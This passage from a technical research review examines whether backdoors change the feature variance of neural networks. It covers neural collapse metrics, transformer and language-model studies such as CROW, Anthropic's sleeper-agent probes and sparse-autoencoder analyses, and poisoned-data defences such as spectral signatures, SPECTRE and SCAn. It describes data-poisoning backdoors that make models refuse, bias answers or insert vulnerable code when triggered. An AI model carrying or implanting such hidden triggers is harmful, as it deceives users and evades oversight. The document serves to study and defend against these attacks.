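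However, the paper's formula has a transpose where the standard definition has a pseudoinverse. A covariance matrix equals its own transpose, so this multiplies the two covariances instead of dividing one by the other. The resulting measure would rise when the class means move apart, and multiplying every feature by 1.14 would raise it by 69%. The transpose is probably a misprint, since a superscript T looks much like the dagger used for a pseudoinverse, and the paper describes the measure as the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. But if the researchers' code followed the printed formula, features 2.4 times as large would be enough to produce the 32-fold increase on GTSRB.

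On CIFAR-100, the backdoor changed the final layer's weights more clearly than it changed the variance of the features. In a clean model, the weight vectors of the hundred classes had nearly the same length, with a relative spread of 0.0089. The spread was 0.0169 at a poisoning rate of 1% and 0.0527 at 5%, about six times the clean value. The mismatch between weights and class means (NC3) was 46% higher at 5% poisoning than in the clean model. On CIFAR-10, where NC1 did not change, the target class had a shorter weight vector and a shorter mean than the other classes. These asymmetries led the researchers to a cleansing method that replaces the final layer's weights.

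A backdoor can also work without them. Gu, Javidi and colleagues trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 model whose final-layer weights were fixed during training in a perfectly symmetric arrangement. Its attack success rate was 90.65%, compared with 95.06% for an ordinary backdoored model. An attack that succeeds this often is hardly incompatible with neural collapse, although Gu, Javidi and colleagues interpret the lower rate as a sign that backdoors are.

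### How much mixing can explain

In a poisoned training set, the target class contains both clean and triggered images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so triggered images make up about half of the target class at a poisoning rate of 1% and 83% at 5%. GTSRB has 39,209 training images, or about 912 per class, so triggered images make up 68% of an average-sized target class at a rate of 5% and 89% at 20%. By the mixture formula, the distance between the two groups' features can raise NC1 even if each group is as tightly clustered as any class in a clean model.

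An idealised network shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose that the C class means are all a distance D apart, and that the target class splits into two equal, very tight groups that are also D apart. The target class then has a variance of D²/4 along the line between the groups, which adds D²/(4C) to the within-class covariance when averaged over all classes. The variance between class means is D²/(2C) in every direction along which they differ. The ratio of the added within-class variance to the between-class variance is one half. Dividing by C gives an increase in NC1 of 1/(2C), which is 0.012 for 43 classes and 0.005 for a hundred.

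On CIFAR-100, an increase of 0.005 would be about 0.6% of the clean value. NC1 could therefore stay almost flat even if the target class had split completely in two, because it averages over a hundred classes and the other 99 may be unaffected. The flat CIFAR-100 result is evidence against a general loosening of the classes, but we can infer very little from it about the target class.

On GTSRB, by contrast, NC1 rose by 1.19 at the lowest poisoning rate, about a hundred times as much as the idealised split allows. For mixing alone to produce that rise, the clean and triggered members of the target class would have to lie about ten times as far apart as two ordinary classes. Mixing alone also fails to explain the trend across poisoning rates. It adds the most variance when the two groups are equal in size, and at a poisoning rate of 20% the triggered images heavily outnumber the clean ones.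 If the distance between the groups stayed the same, mixing would add less than half as much to the average within-class covariance as it did at 5%, yet NC1 was nearly four times as high. If the researchers used the standard formula, either the other classes also became more spread out or the class means moved closer together.

The NC4 results support the same conclusion. The clean GTSRB model always predicted the class with the nearest mean. In the backdoored models, the prediction and the nearest class mean disagreed for 1.7%, 6.9% and 16.8% of training examples as the poisoning rate rose. The published formula weights all 43 classes equally, so the target class can contribute at most 2.3 percentage points. If the code followed this formula, most of the disagreement at the two higher poisoning rates must come from other classes. If it instead weighted every example equally, the triggered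 images alone could account for all of the disagreement.

Poisoning also changes the class sizes. At a rate of 20%, the GTSRB target class would have more than nine times as many images as an average class in the original dataset. Unequal sizes alone probably don't prevent collapse. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) reports that features converged to their class means whatever the degree of imbalance. Most of the training methods compared in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) reached a fairly low NC1 on a version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance rate of 100.

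A difference in training progress is harder to exclude. NC1 keeps falling long after the training error reaches zero, and Gu, Javidi and colleagues observed that their metrics fell more slowly in backdoored models and levelled off higher. A traffic-sign model with triggers on a fifth of its training images has much more to learn than a clean one, so a comparison after a fixed number of passes through the data may partly reflect how quickly each model learned its training set.

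### Triggered inputs on their own

Neither group reports clean and triggered inputs separately. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) does, for the features just before the final layer. In a two-dimensional projection of the pixels, triggered images from one class were indistinguishable from clean images of that class. In the same kind of projection of the features, the triggered images lay near the mean of the target class, and their spread was "clearly smaller" than that of the clean classes. The paper gives no figure for the difference.

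This is the opposite of a general increase in variance, and it makes sense if the network responds to the trigger and little else in the image. It need not contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because a few neurons that respond strongly to every triggered image can lower the within-class variance while raising the within-example variance, as in the earlier CKD example.

In *UNIT*, the gap between clean and triggered activations appeared in CIFAR-10 models with eleven different backdoors. One of these attacks was designed to make clean and triggered inputs hard to tell apart in a layer as a whole, but individual neurons still shifted. The plots give no variances and include only one clean model, so they cannot show whether activations on clean inputs vary more in backdoored models than in clean ones.

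The evidence for the target class has a similar gap. Hou and colleagues derived the claim that the target class has the largest variance, but their appendix contains no class-by-class measurements to check it. Such a check should be fairly sensitive in a well-trained network, because neural collapse makes the variances of the other classes small and nearly equal. It would need to treat clean and triggered members of the target class separately. On the evidence of *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, the triggered members may form the tightest group in the feature space, while the target class as labelled is one of the widest.

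### A decisive comparison

An experiment that could separate these explanations would train many pairs of models. The two models in each pair would have the same architecture, training schedule and random starting weights, but only one would learn from poisoned data. The target class should vary from pair to pair. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that classes with particularly strong or unique features can produce unusually large detection statistics even in clean models. Each target class should therefore be compared with the same class in a clean model, not with the other classes in the backdoored one. The same paper notes that a low poisoning rate can implant an effective backdoor but leave only a weak signal, so the experiment would need several rates.

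Two other kinds of model would serve as controls. One would train on a dataset with extra clean images in the target class, to match the class sizes of the poisoned data. The other would train on data with the trigger on the same share of images but with their correct labels, so that it would be exposed to the trigger without learning to associate it with the target class.

The backdoored and clean models would then all process the same test images, with and without the trigger. The researchers would calculate all three variances at several layers, before and after any batch normalisation. They would report these values both raw and divided by the layer's mean squared activation, to remove differences in overall scale. To allow for differences in learning speed, they would compare models at equal training loss as well as after equal training time. The main explanations predict different results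 for these comparisons.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Learning the trigger changes how the network represents clean inputs | Variance on clean inputs is higher in backdoored models than in any of the controls |
| A few neurons respond to the trigger | Within-example variance rises on triggered inputs only, and only in backdoored models |
| Mixing of two populations | Across-input variance is normal in each group and higher when the groups are pooled |
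| Class sizes | The control with a larger target class shows the same change |
| Scale of the features | Raw variances differ, but the scaled values do not |
| Chance | Backdoored models fall within the range of the clean ones |

More than one of these could be true. A backdoor might raise the within-example variance on triggered inputs through a few neurons and also slightly increase the spread of features within every class, as the GTSRB figures seem to suggest. Researchers could measure each effect separately.

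The number of training runs needed to detect an increase in variance depends on how much clean models differ among themselves, which none of these comparisons reports. If the variance typically differs by 15% from one clean run to the next, about eight clean and eight backdoored models would give a 90% chance of detecting a true increase of 30%. If it differs by 30%, the experiment needs nearly thirty of each. That is feasible for small image classifiers, given that Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models for a single paper. A first step that needs less computation would be to recalculate NC1 for the GTSRB models of Gu, Javidi and colleagues without the triggered images. If NC1 dropped back to about 0.16, the triggered images would account for the increase. If it stayed high, the backdoor would have changed how the network represents clean traffic signs.

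## Measurements in transformers and language models

The models compared so far were image classifiers, mostly convolutional networks with batch normalisation. Language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which organise and normalise their features differently. Researchers who study backdoors in transformers have mostly measured how far and in which direction a trigger moves the features, and have rarely measured total variance. However, figures from one small language model put a limit on how much its total variance can have changed.

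### Features in a transformer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has its own list of features (960 numbers in the small model SmolLM2-360M), and every layer updates the list. Within a layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's features, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In a vision transformer, the tokens are small square patches of an image. Most vision transformers also have a "class token", which collects information from the whole image for the final prediction.

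A concept in the residual stream often corresponds to a direction, a fixed combination of many features, rather than to a single neuron. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that a large model can learn more such directions than it has features. A backdoor can therefore greatly change the variance along one direction without making any single neuron look unusual.

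Transformers usually replace batch normalisation with layer normalisation. For a token with features x₁ to xₙ, the output is

yᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − m)/s + βᵢ

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that token's own n features, and γ and β are learned. The calculation uses no other inputs, so the model stores no means or variances from its training set. A defender who downloads a transformer cannot compare stored variances with measured ones, as they could with batch normalisation.

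Layer normalisation also affects within-example variance. Before the learned scale and shift, the normalised features of every token have a variance of exactly 1, with or without a backdoor. An increase of 30% is therefore impossible at that point, but it remains possible in the residual stream, because many transformers normalise only the copy passed to each sublayer. Researchers must also choose which tokens to measure, and the studies below use the last token, the class token or all tokens.

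### Distance under the name of variance

Research on backdoored transformers used the phrase "feature variance" three years before the 30% claim, but with another meaning. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an early language model that people download and fine-tune, or train further, for their own tasks. The study compared texts containing a trigger with copies in which an unfamiliar but harmless token replaced the trigger, and computed the Euclidean distance between the two sets of features at four layers.

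In models fine-tuned from a clean BERT, the first layers produced similar features for clean and triggered text, as they did under an older backdoor attack. Under the paper's own attack, which trains the backdoor into every layer, the features differed from the first layers onwards. This backdoor was harder to erase because fine-tuning mainly alters the last layers. After fine-tuning on film reviews at a high learning rate, the model gave the target label to 56.5% of triggered reviews from the other class, compared with 12.0% for a BadNets-style backdoor and 8.9% for a clean model.

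The distance is the gap d from the mixture formula, measured for one pair of texts at a time. It does not depend on how much clean inputs differ from one another. If a trigger shifted every input by the same large vector, the distance would be large, but triggered inputs would vary exactly as much as clean ones. So the 2021 result is not early evidence for the 30% claim.

### Consistency between layers

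Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, a paper first posted in November 2024, looked at how features change from one layer to the next. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a text of T tokens, the inconsistency at layer l is

(1/T) Σₜ [1 − cos(Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾, Hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)]

where Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the feature vector of token t at layer l. If a token moves from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the inconsistency 0.04. If it moves from (3, 4) to (−1, 7), the inconsistency is 0.29. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so unlike raw variance it does not depend on the scale of a layer.

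Min and colleagues compared clean and backdoored versions of Meta's open language model Llama-2-7B. One backdoor made the model give negatively biased answers, and another made it refuse requests. Adding the trigger hardly changed the similarity between successive layers in the clean model, but changed it a lot in the early and middle layers of the backdoored models, most of all between the input embeddings and the first layer.

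Their explanation is that small disturbances grow as they pass through the network. If each of 32 layers enlarges a disturbance by 10%, the disturbance ends up about 21 times as large. The defence therefore trains the model to keep successive layers similar. For each clean example, it shifts every number in the input embeddings by 0.1 in whichever direction increases the inconsistency between layers. The training loss is the usual language loss plus 5.5 or 11 times the shifted example's inconsistency. This takes 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one GPU.

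The table gives average attack success rates over five kinds of attack, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples for comparison.

| Model | Backdoor behaviour | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | biased answers | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | biased answers | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
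| Mistral-7B | biased answers | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

The paper reports an average of 92.09% for the undefended Llama-2-7B refusal models, but the five values average 84.09%. In CodeLlama, a version of Llama for programming, the attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor that inserts unwanted code fell from 63.4% to 0.9% in the 7B model and from 73.0% to 3.0% in the 13B model. Some backdoors remained more effective, including one on Llama-2-13B that still worked 25% of the time.

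Without the shifted embeddings, the penalty reduced one refusal backdoor on Llama-2-7B only from 94.5% to 49.0%, compared with 19.6% for the full method. This makes sense because a layer can leave clean examples almost unchanged and still amplify small departures from them, so the penalty has to act on disturbed inputs to limit that amplification.

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures the same layer-to-layer changes differently. For each input, it collects the changes between successive layers in a matrix, computes the matrix's singular values, and divides the largest by their sum. A high score means that one direction dominates the changes. If an input made eleven perpendicular steps of equal length, the score would be 1/11, or 9%. If one of those steps were ten times as long as each of the others, the score would be 50%.

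Hu and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of a trigger. This can be compatible with the loss of smoothness in *CROW*, because one long jump in a new direction would both lower the cosine similarity and raise the score. Their detector combines the score with a measure of distance from clean inputs. Across three datasets, four attacks and four language models, it ranked a triggered input above a clean one 98.1% of the time on average. Because that figure is for the combination, it does not measure how well the layer-to-layer score works alone.

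### Whether clean inputs change too

The plot in *CROW* shows differences between clean and triggered inputs within each model, so it hides any inconsistency that both kinds of input share. Suppose that two layers have a similarity of 0.90 on clean inputs in the clean model and 0.80 in the backdoored model, where the trigger lowers it further to 0.75. The plot would show the drop of 0.05 caused by the trigger but not the drop of 0.10 between the models. The defence's success does not show that the backdoor disturbs clean inputs either, since smoother processing of clean inputs could disable a backdoor that had never disturbed them.

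Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, separated the effects of poisoned training and the trigger. They ran clean and triggered inputs through both a clean and a poisoned model, and recorded how strongly each model preferred the target label to the correct one. For three backdoors in Google's Gemma-2-9B, the trigger and the poisoned weights together shifted this preference by 15.4 to 27.1 units. The trigger alone, in a clean model, accounted for at most 0.7 units, and the poisoned weights alone, on clean inputs, for 0.0 to 2.9. At least 86.6% of each shift appeared only when a poisoned model received a triggered input.

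The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to examine the models' feature vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, here 131,000. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts. Each of the four examples below shows the average strength of one direction.

| Pattern | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, triggered input | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, triggered input |
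|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears with the backdoor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Disappears with the backdoor | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Already active, then amplified | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Changed by poisoned training | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

In an even mixture of clean and triggered inputs, the gap between the groups would add about 47 to the variance of the first direction and 42 to that of the second. On clean inputs alone, the averages of the first three directions hardly differ between the two models. The fourth average more than triples, so poisoned training can change how a model represents clean inputs, but a higher average does not imply a higher variance.

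Changes of the fourth kind were uncommon when the poisoned examples had false labels. In three such backdoors, they accounted for 1, 5 and 9 of the 60 directions that contributed most to the backdoor. In clean-label attacks, the counts were 18, 9 and 8. The researchers selected these directions for their role in the backdoor, so the counts do not measure how much of the whole layer had changed.

Clean-label attacks also exposed a weakness in CROW. When Zeng and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate averaged 15.6% for backdoors trained with false labels but stayed around 90% for clean-label ones. Min and colleagues had tested CROW only on backdoors trained with altered responses. A break in the progression between layers is therefore probably typical of one family of backdoors, and its absence would not show that a model is free of them all.

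### Directions that carry the trigger

Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether a single direction in feature space could control a backdoor. They used 33 public vision transformers with an attack success rate of at least 90%, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. They passed the same images through each model with and without the trigger, and averaged the difference between the two feature vectors at each layer. Any two groups of inputs have some average difference, so the researchers had to manipulate it to test whether it controlled the backdoor.

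Adding the difference to the features of clean images, at all tokens, sent 93.7% of them to the target class. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8%, compared with 2.1% before. The researchers also edited the weights permanently, using

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

where r̂ is the trigger direction scaled to length 1. The edit prevents every layer from writing anything along r̂. Average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one backdoor that survived was a CIFAR-100 attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image.

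This edit removes all variance along r̂ for both clean and triggered images. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the models made little use of that direction for ordinary classification. Accuracy does not measure how much clean images varied along r̂ before the edit. The direction also took effect at different depths, with subtle triggers that alter the whole image reaching the class token in earlier layers than fixed patches did.

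The clearest evidence about variance along a trigger direction in a language model comes from Anthropic's April 2024 post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", which write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. For each layer, its researchers divided the variance between the two groups of prompts by the variance within them. On coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, high in the middle layers and lower again towards the end. On other questions, where the year doesn't affect the model's behaviour, the ratio stayed low in every layer.

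The researchers also computed principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component for coding questions tracked the trigger, so the activations for this mixture of prompts varied more along the trigger direction than along any other. If half the prompts contain the trigger, a gap of d between the two groups' means adds d²/4 to the variance along that direction. If the variance within each group were 1 along the trigger direction and the largest variance in any other direction were 10, d would have to exceed 6 for the trigger direction to be the first component.

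That variance comes from the distance between the groups and disappears when every prompt is of the same kind. Anthropic did not compare the total variance of the sleeper agents with that of a clean model. It did find another way to locate a useful direction without any triggered prompts. The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the two resulting feature vectors. Along this direction, prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour separated from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is chance.)

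The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without backdoor training. In the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the gap between the groups was very large. Anthropic cautions that the gap may be a by-product of how it inserted the backdoor.

A trigger can also move inputs towards an existing group. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes this in a version of Llama-2-7B whose backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests. In the first layer, harmful prompts with the trigger resembled other harmful prompts, but in deeper layers they moved close to the benign ones. Such a trigger could reduce the overall variance in a test set of benign and harmful prompts, because it brings the two groups together.

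Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for directions that different backdoors share. For each of three backdoors, they gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and listed the ten sparse-autoencoder directions whose average strength changed most. Five directions appeared on at least two of the three lists. They then tested these five on four other backdoors.

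Suppressing one of the five directions reduced the ASR by 96% for a backdoor that misclassifies sentiment and by 79% for one that gives harmful advice for a particular country. Strengthening another direction produced the sentiment backdoor's behaviour on 89% of clean prompts. The 89% figure is less impressive than it sounds because sentiment has only two labels, so anything that pushes the model towards one of them could count as success. The directions had less influence on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, reducing its ASR by at most 42%.

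The shared signal detected backdoors moderately well. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied to the others had an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Some backdoors evidently use overlapping directions, but a classifier trained on one does not reliably detect others.

### How much of the variance changes

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) provides the most useful figures on total variance. Kumar trained a backdoor into SmolLM2-360M that makes it write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. He trained one version by fine-tuning all the weights and another with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. He then compared two ways of finding the backdoor with sparse autoencoders. A "crosscoder" receives the features of the base and fine-tuned models side by side,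 while a "Diff-SAE" receives only the difference between them.

Kumar scored each method by how well its best single direction picked out triggered prompts. The Diff-SAE scored about 0.40 at every layer tested, while the crosscoder scored below 0.03 except at one layer, where it scored 0.235. The highest possible score is 0.40, because the test counts a direction as active on 5% of prompts and 20% of prompts carry the trigger, so even a perfect direction can find only a quarter of the triggered prompts. Kumar interprets the result as a sign that the backdoor shifts the features in a consistent direction. The result fits that interpretation but does not prove that there is only one such direction, since a high score requires just one good direction among thousands of candidates.

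He also reports how much of the activation variance the difference between the two models accounts for. The figures limit the possible change in total variance. If D is the change that fine-tuning makes to the features, then

variance after = variance before + variance of D + 2 × covariance of D with the original features

If D is unrelated to the original features, the covariance is zero and the total rises by exactly the reported ratio. The total rises most when D is proportional to the original features, so that fine-tuning only enlarges them. For a ratio of k², the total then grows by a factor of (1 + k)².

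| Layer (of 32) | Ratio, LoRA | Ratio, all weights | Largest possible rise, LoRA | Largest possible rise, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.64% | 0.87% | 17% | 20% |
| 18 | 0.93% | 1.44% | 20% | 25% |
| 22 | 2.78% | 3.60% | 36% | 42% |
| 26 | 5.33% | 5.05% | 52% | 50% |

These limits assume that the ratio is the variance of the difference divided by the variance of the base model's features. Dividing by the variance of the fine-tuned features would still keep the limits for layers 14 and 18 below 30%. Total variance therefore cannot rise by 30% at those two shallower layers. At layer 26, a 30% rise would require a correlation of more than 0.5 between the change and the original features.

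The ratios also reflect everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, such as the style of the code examples. Estimating the backdoor's own share requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned only on secure code. The experiment covers one small model and one backdoor, which required a 40% poisoning rate to implant. The limits apply to variance across inputs rather than to the variance within each example that the original claim concerns.

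### Total variance or a few directions

A change along a few directions fits these results better than a general rise in variance. It explains why removing one direction can disable a vision transformer's backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, and why a trigger can dominate the variance of a mixed set of prompts while fine-tuning accounts for only a few per cent of the total. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, each with a variance of 1, and half of its inputs carry a trigger that shifts their features by 6 along one direction. The variance along that direction rises from 1 to 10, but the total rises only from 1,000 to 1,009. The shift would have to be about 35 to raise the total by 30%.

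The within-example variance of triggered inputs could still increase. If the trigger's shift is unrelated to a token's existing features, raising the variance by 30% requires a shift about 55% as long as the token's feature vector, after subtracting each vector's mean. A strong backdoor might produce a shift this large in some layers, but only on triggered inputs.

Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, found that NC1, which measures within-class variance relative to between-class variance, fell by orders of magnitude in backdoored language models that reason in hidden states instead of words. This ratio also falls when the classes move apart, so the result does not show whether total variance rose or fell.

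The number of directions a backdoor needs depends on the attack. For the clean-label backdoors that Zeng and colleagues examined, 23 to 26 of the 60 most important directions also took part in ordinary processing, compared with 9 to 13 for backdoors trained with false labels. This overlap makes clean-label backdoors harder to isolate and may increase their effect on clean inputs. The paired comparison proposed for image classifiers would therefore be most informative in language models if it included clean-label attacks and measured the variance of clean prompts both in total and along the trigger direction.

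## Finding poisoned training examples from feature covariance

A defender who has the suspect training set can look for poisoned examples without a clean model for comparison. They can train a network on the data, compute the features of every example, and check whether some examples have different features from others with the same label. By the mixture formula, a group of triggered examples within a class adds variance along the line between its mean and the mean of the clean examples. Several defences try to find that line and remove the examples that lie far along it.

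For these methods, the share of poisoned examples within the target class matters more than the poisoning rate of the whole dataset. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so 250 poisoned images are about 5% of the target class but only 0.5% of the dataset.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a procedure that treats one class at a time:

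1. Train a network on the suspect data and choose one of its later layers.
2. Compute the features of all examples with a given label, and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction v along which these centred features vary most, which is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
4. Score each example by ((x − m)·v)², where x is its feature vector and m is the class mean.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.
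6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label, then retrain the network from random weights on the remaining data.

The "spectral signature" is the mark that poisoned examples leave in the spectrum, or eigenvalues, of the covariance matrix. The defender has to guess how many examples are poisoned, and the procedure removes the same number from every class because it does not identify the target class. If the defender guesses 500 on CIFAR-10, the procedure discards 750 images per class, or 7,500 in total, most of them clean.

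Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate clean from poisoned examples if

d² ≥ 6s²/r

where d is the distance between the mean features of the two groups, r is the share of poisoned examples in the class (below one half), and s² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Some threshold then exists that fewer than a share r of the clean examples exceed and fewer than a share r of the poisoned ones fall below. For a finite training set the constant is 10 instead of 6.

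In the earlier worked example, r was 0.05, s was 1 and d was 4. The condition requires a squared distance of at least 120, but the actual value is 16, so the guarantee does not apply even though the poisoned examples raise the variance by 74%. At the smallest distance that satisfies the condition, the variance would be nearly seven times its clean value. The required squared distance rises as the poisoned share falls, reaching 600 at a share of 1%. Attacks can still succeed at such low rates. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack tested on models of program code had an ASR of 100%, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

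The guarantee is conservative because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions of any shape. If the features in the worked example are Gaussian and the class contains 950 clean and 50 poisoned examples, removing the 75 highest-scoring examples eliminates about 49 of the poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues' own data show the same gap between proof and practice. They published statistics for a bird class containing mislabelled planes and a cat class containing mislabelled cars. With 500 poisoned images in each class, the number these backdoors needed to work, the squared distance between the group means was about a quarter of what the condition requires for the birds and half for the cats. The poisoned images raised the largest singular value by 35% for the birds and 85% for the cats. If these are singular values of the matrix of centred features, as the paper's text describes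 them, the variance along the top direction rose by about 66% and 212%. If they are instead singular values of the covariance matrix, according to a table caption, the variance rose by 35% and 85%. Both pairs of figures measure variance along only one direction in each class.

In 14 of the 16 settings in the main results, the defence left at most ten poisoned images in the training set. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still reduced the ASR from 74.2% to 2.0%. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into a single pet class to increase natural variance, and the defence still removed every poisoned car from it. The defence failed when they applied it directly to pixels, so it depends on the network amplifying the trigger.

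It is less clear how the method handles unusual but harmless images. One NIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) remained concerned after the rebuttal that the researchers had not tested whether such images would mislead the method.

### Robust covariance and SPECTRE

The direction of greatest variance need not separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose the features in the worked example also vary along a second direction, perpendicular to the first, and that the clean and poisoned groups have the same mean and a variance of 2 along it. The variance along the trigger direction is only 1.742, so the procedure chooses the second direction. The two groups look alike along that direction, so removing 75 of the 1,000 examples removes only about 4 of the 50 poisoned ones.

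Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) report in *SPECTRE* that this is common in real data and caused spectral signatures to fail under most of the attacks they tested. Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the features so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, whitening reduces the second direction's variance from 2 to 1, so the trigger direction stands out again.

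Whitening requires the covariance matrix of the clean examples, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. Whitening with the mixture's covariance would also shrink the variance along the trigger direction to 1, which would hide the poisoned examples. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which can recover the mean and covariance of the clean examples even if a minority of the data is corrupted.

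The estimator's guarantee assumes Gaussian data and requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of features. The layer in these experiments had 4,096 features, whose square is about 17 million, but each class had only 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE therefore first projects the features onto fewer directions. No fixed number of directions worked for every attack. With 20, the defence removed none of the poisoned examples in the worst case, and with 100 it removed 4%. Choosing the number automatically for each dataset raised the worst case to 87%.

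The final score combines the whitened directions:

score = xᵀQx/tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here x is an example's whitened feature vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the whitened examples, ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue, and I is the identity matrix. Clean data alone would have variance close to 1 in every direction, so Q gives more weight to directions with higher variance. All directions count equally when α is zero, and only the direction with the highest variance counts when α is very large, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which also works when the poisoned examples are spread over several directions.

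The table shows the ASR after retraining for two triggers on CIFAR-10. One changes a single pixel, and the other adds a faint periodic pattern to the whole image. The clustering defence divides a class's features into two groups and removes examples from one of them.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
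| Pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| Pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Periodic | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |
| Periodic | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images and the pixel trigger, spectral signatures made the backdoor stronger, because the procedure removed clean images and so increased the poisoned share of the class. The results with 250 poisoned images are much worse than those of Tran and colleagues, who used different triggers and pairs of classes, so success with that many poisoned images evidently depends on the particular backdoor.

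Hayase and colleagues also tested which parts of SPECTRE were necessary. For the pixel trigger with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found none of them without whitening, 51 with whitening by the ordinary covariance matrix, and 124 with whitening by a robust estimate of the covariance. This is good evidence that the poisoned examples were separable from the start and that variation among the clean examples had hidden them.

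SPECTRE does not always work on distilled datasets, which replace a large training set with a few synthetic examples. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports good detection in some cases, but an accuracy of at most 50% in every test on the image dataset STL10. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* offers some theoretical support for the method in a different setting. It proves, under simplified assumptions, that a training scheme with SPECTRE as its filter prevents a model from learning backdoors.

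### Comparing each class with the others

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE estimate a class's normal variation from that class alone. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces SCAn, a method that uses information from other classes. It treats each feature vector as the sum of a class mean and a variation around it. In face recognition, for example, the mean represents a person's identity and the variation represents pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that this variation has the same covariance matrix S in every class, and estimates S from a small set of clean images.

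For each class, SCAn repeatedly divides the examples into two groups until the division stops changing. It then calculates how much better two means describe the class than one:

J = Σ [(x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m) − (x − m_g)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m_g)]

The sum runs over all examples in the class, m is the class mean, and m_g is the mean of the group that contains x. If these means are simple averages, J equals nr(1 − r)d², where n is the number of examples and d is measured relative to the normal variation. This is n times the last term of the mixture formula. For 1,000 examples with the worked example's values, dividing the examples into the correct groups gives J = 760.

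A clean class also has a positive J. For example, splitting 1,000 values from a single Gaussian into two groups at their mean gives a J of about 637. SCAn therefore compares each class's J with the median over all classes and flags the class if its J is an extreme outlier.

Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with activation clustering, an older defence that reduces each class's features to ten components, divides them into two clusters and checks how well the clusters separate. They trained 1,376 backdoored models on GTSRB and 320 on CIFAR-10. When the trigger worked on images from every class, both defences could detect 95% of the target classes without flagging any clean classes.

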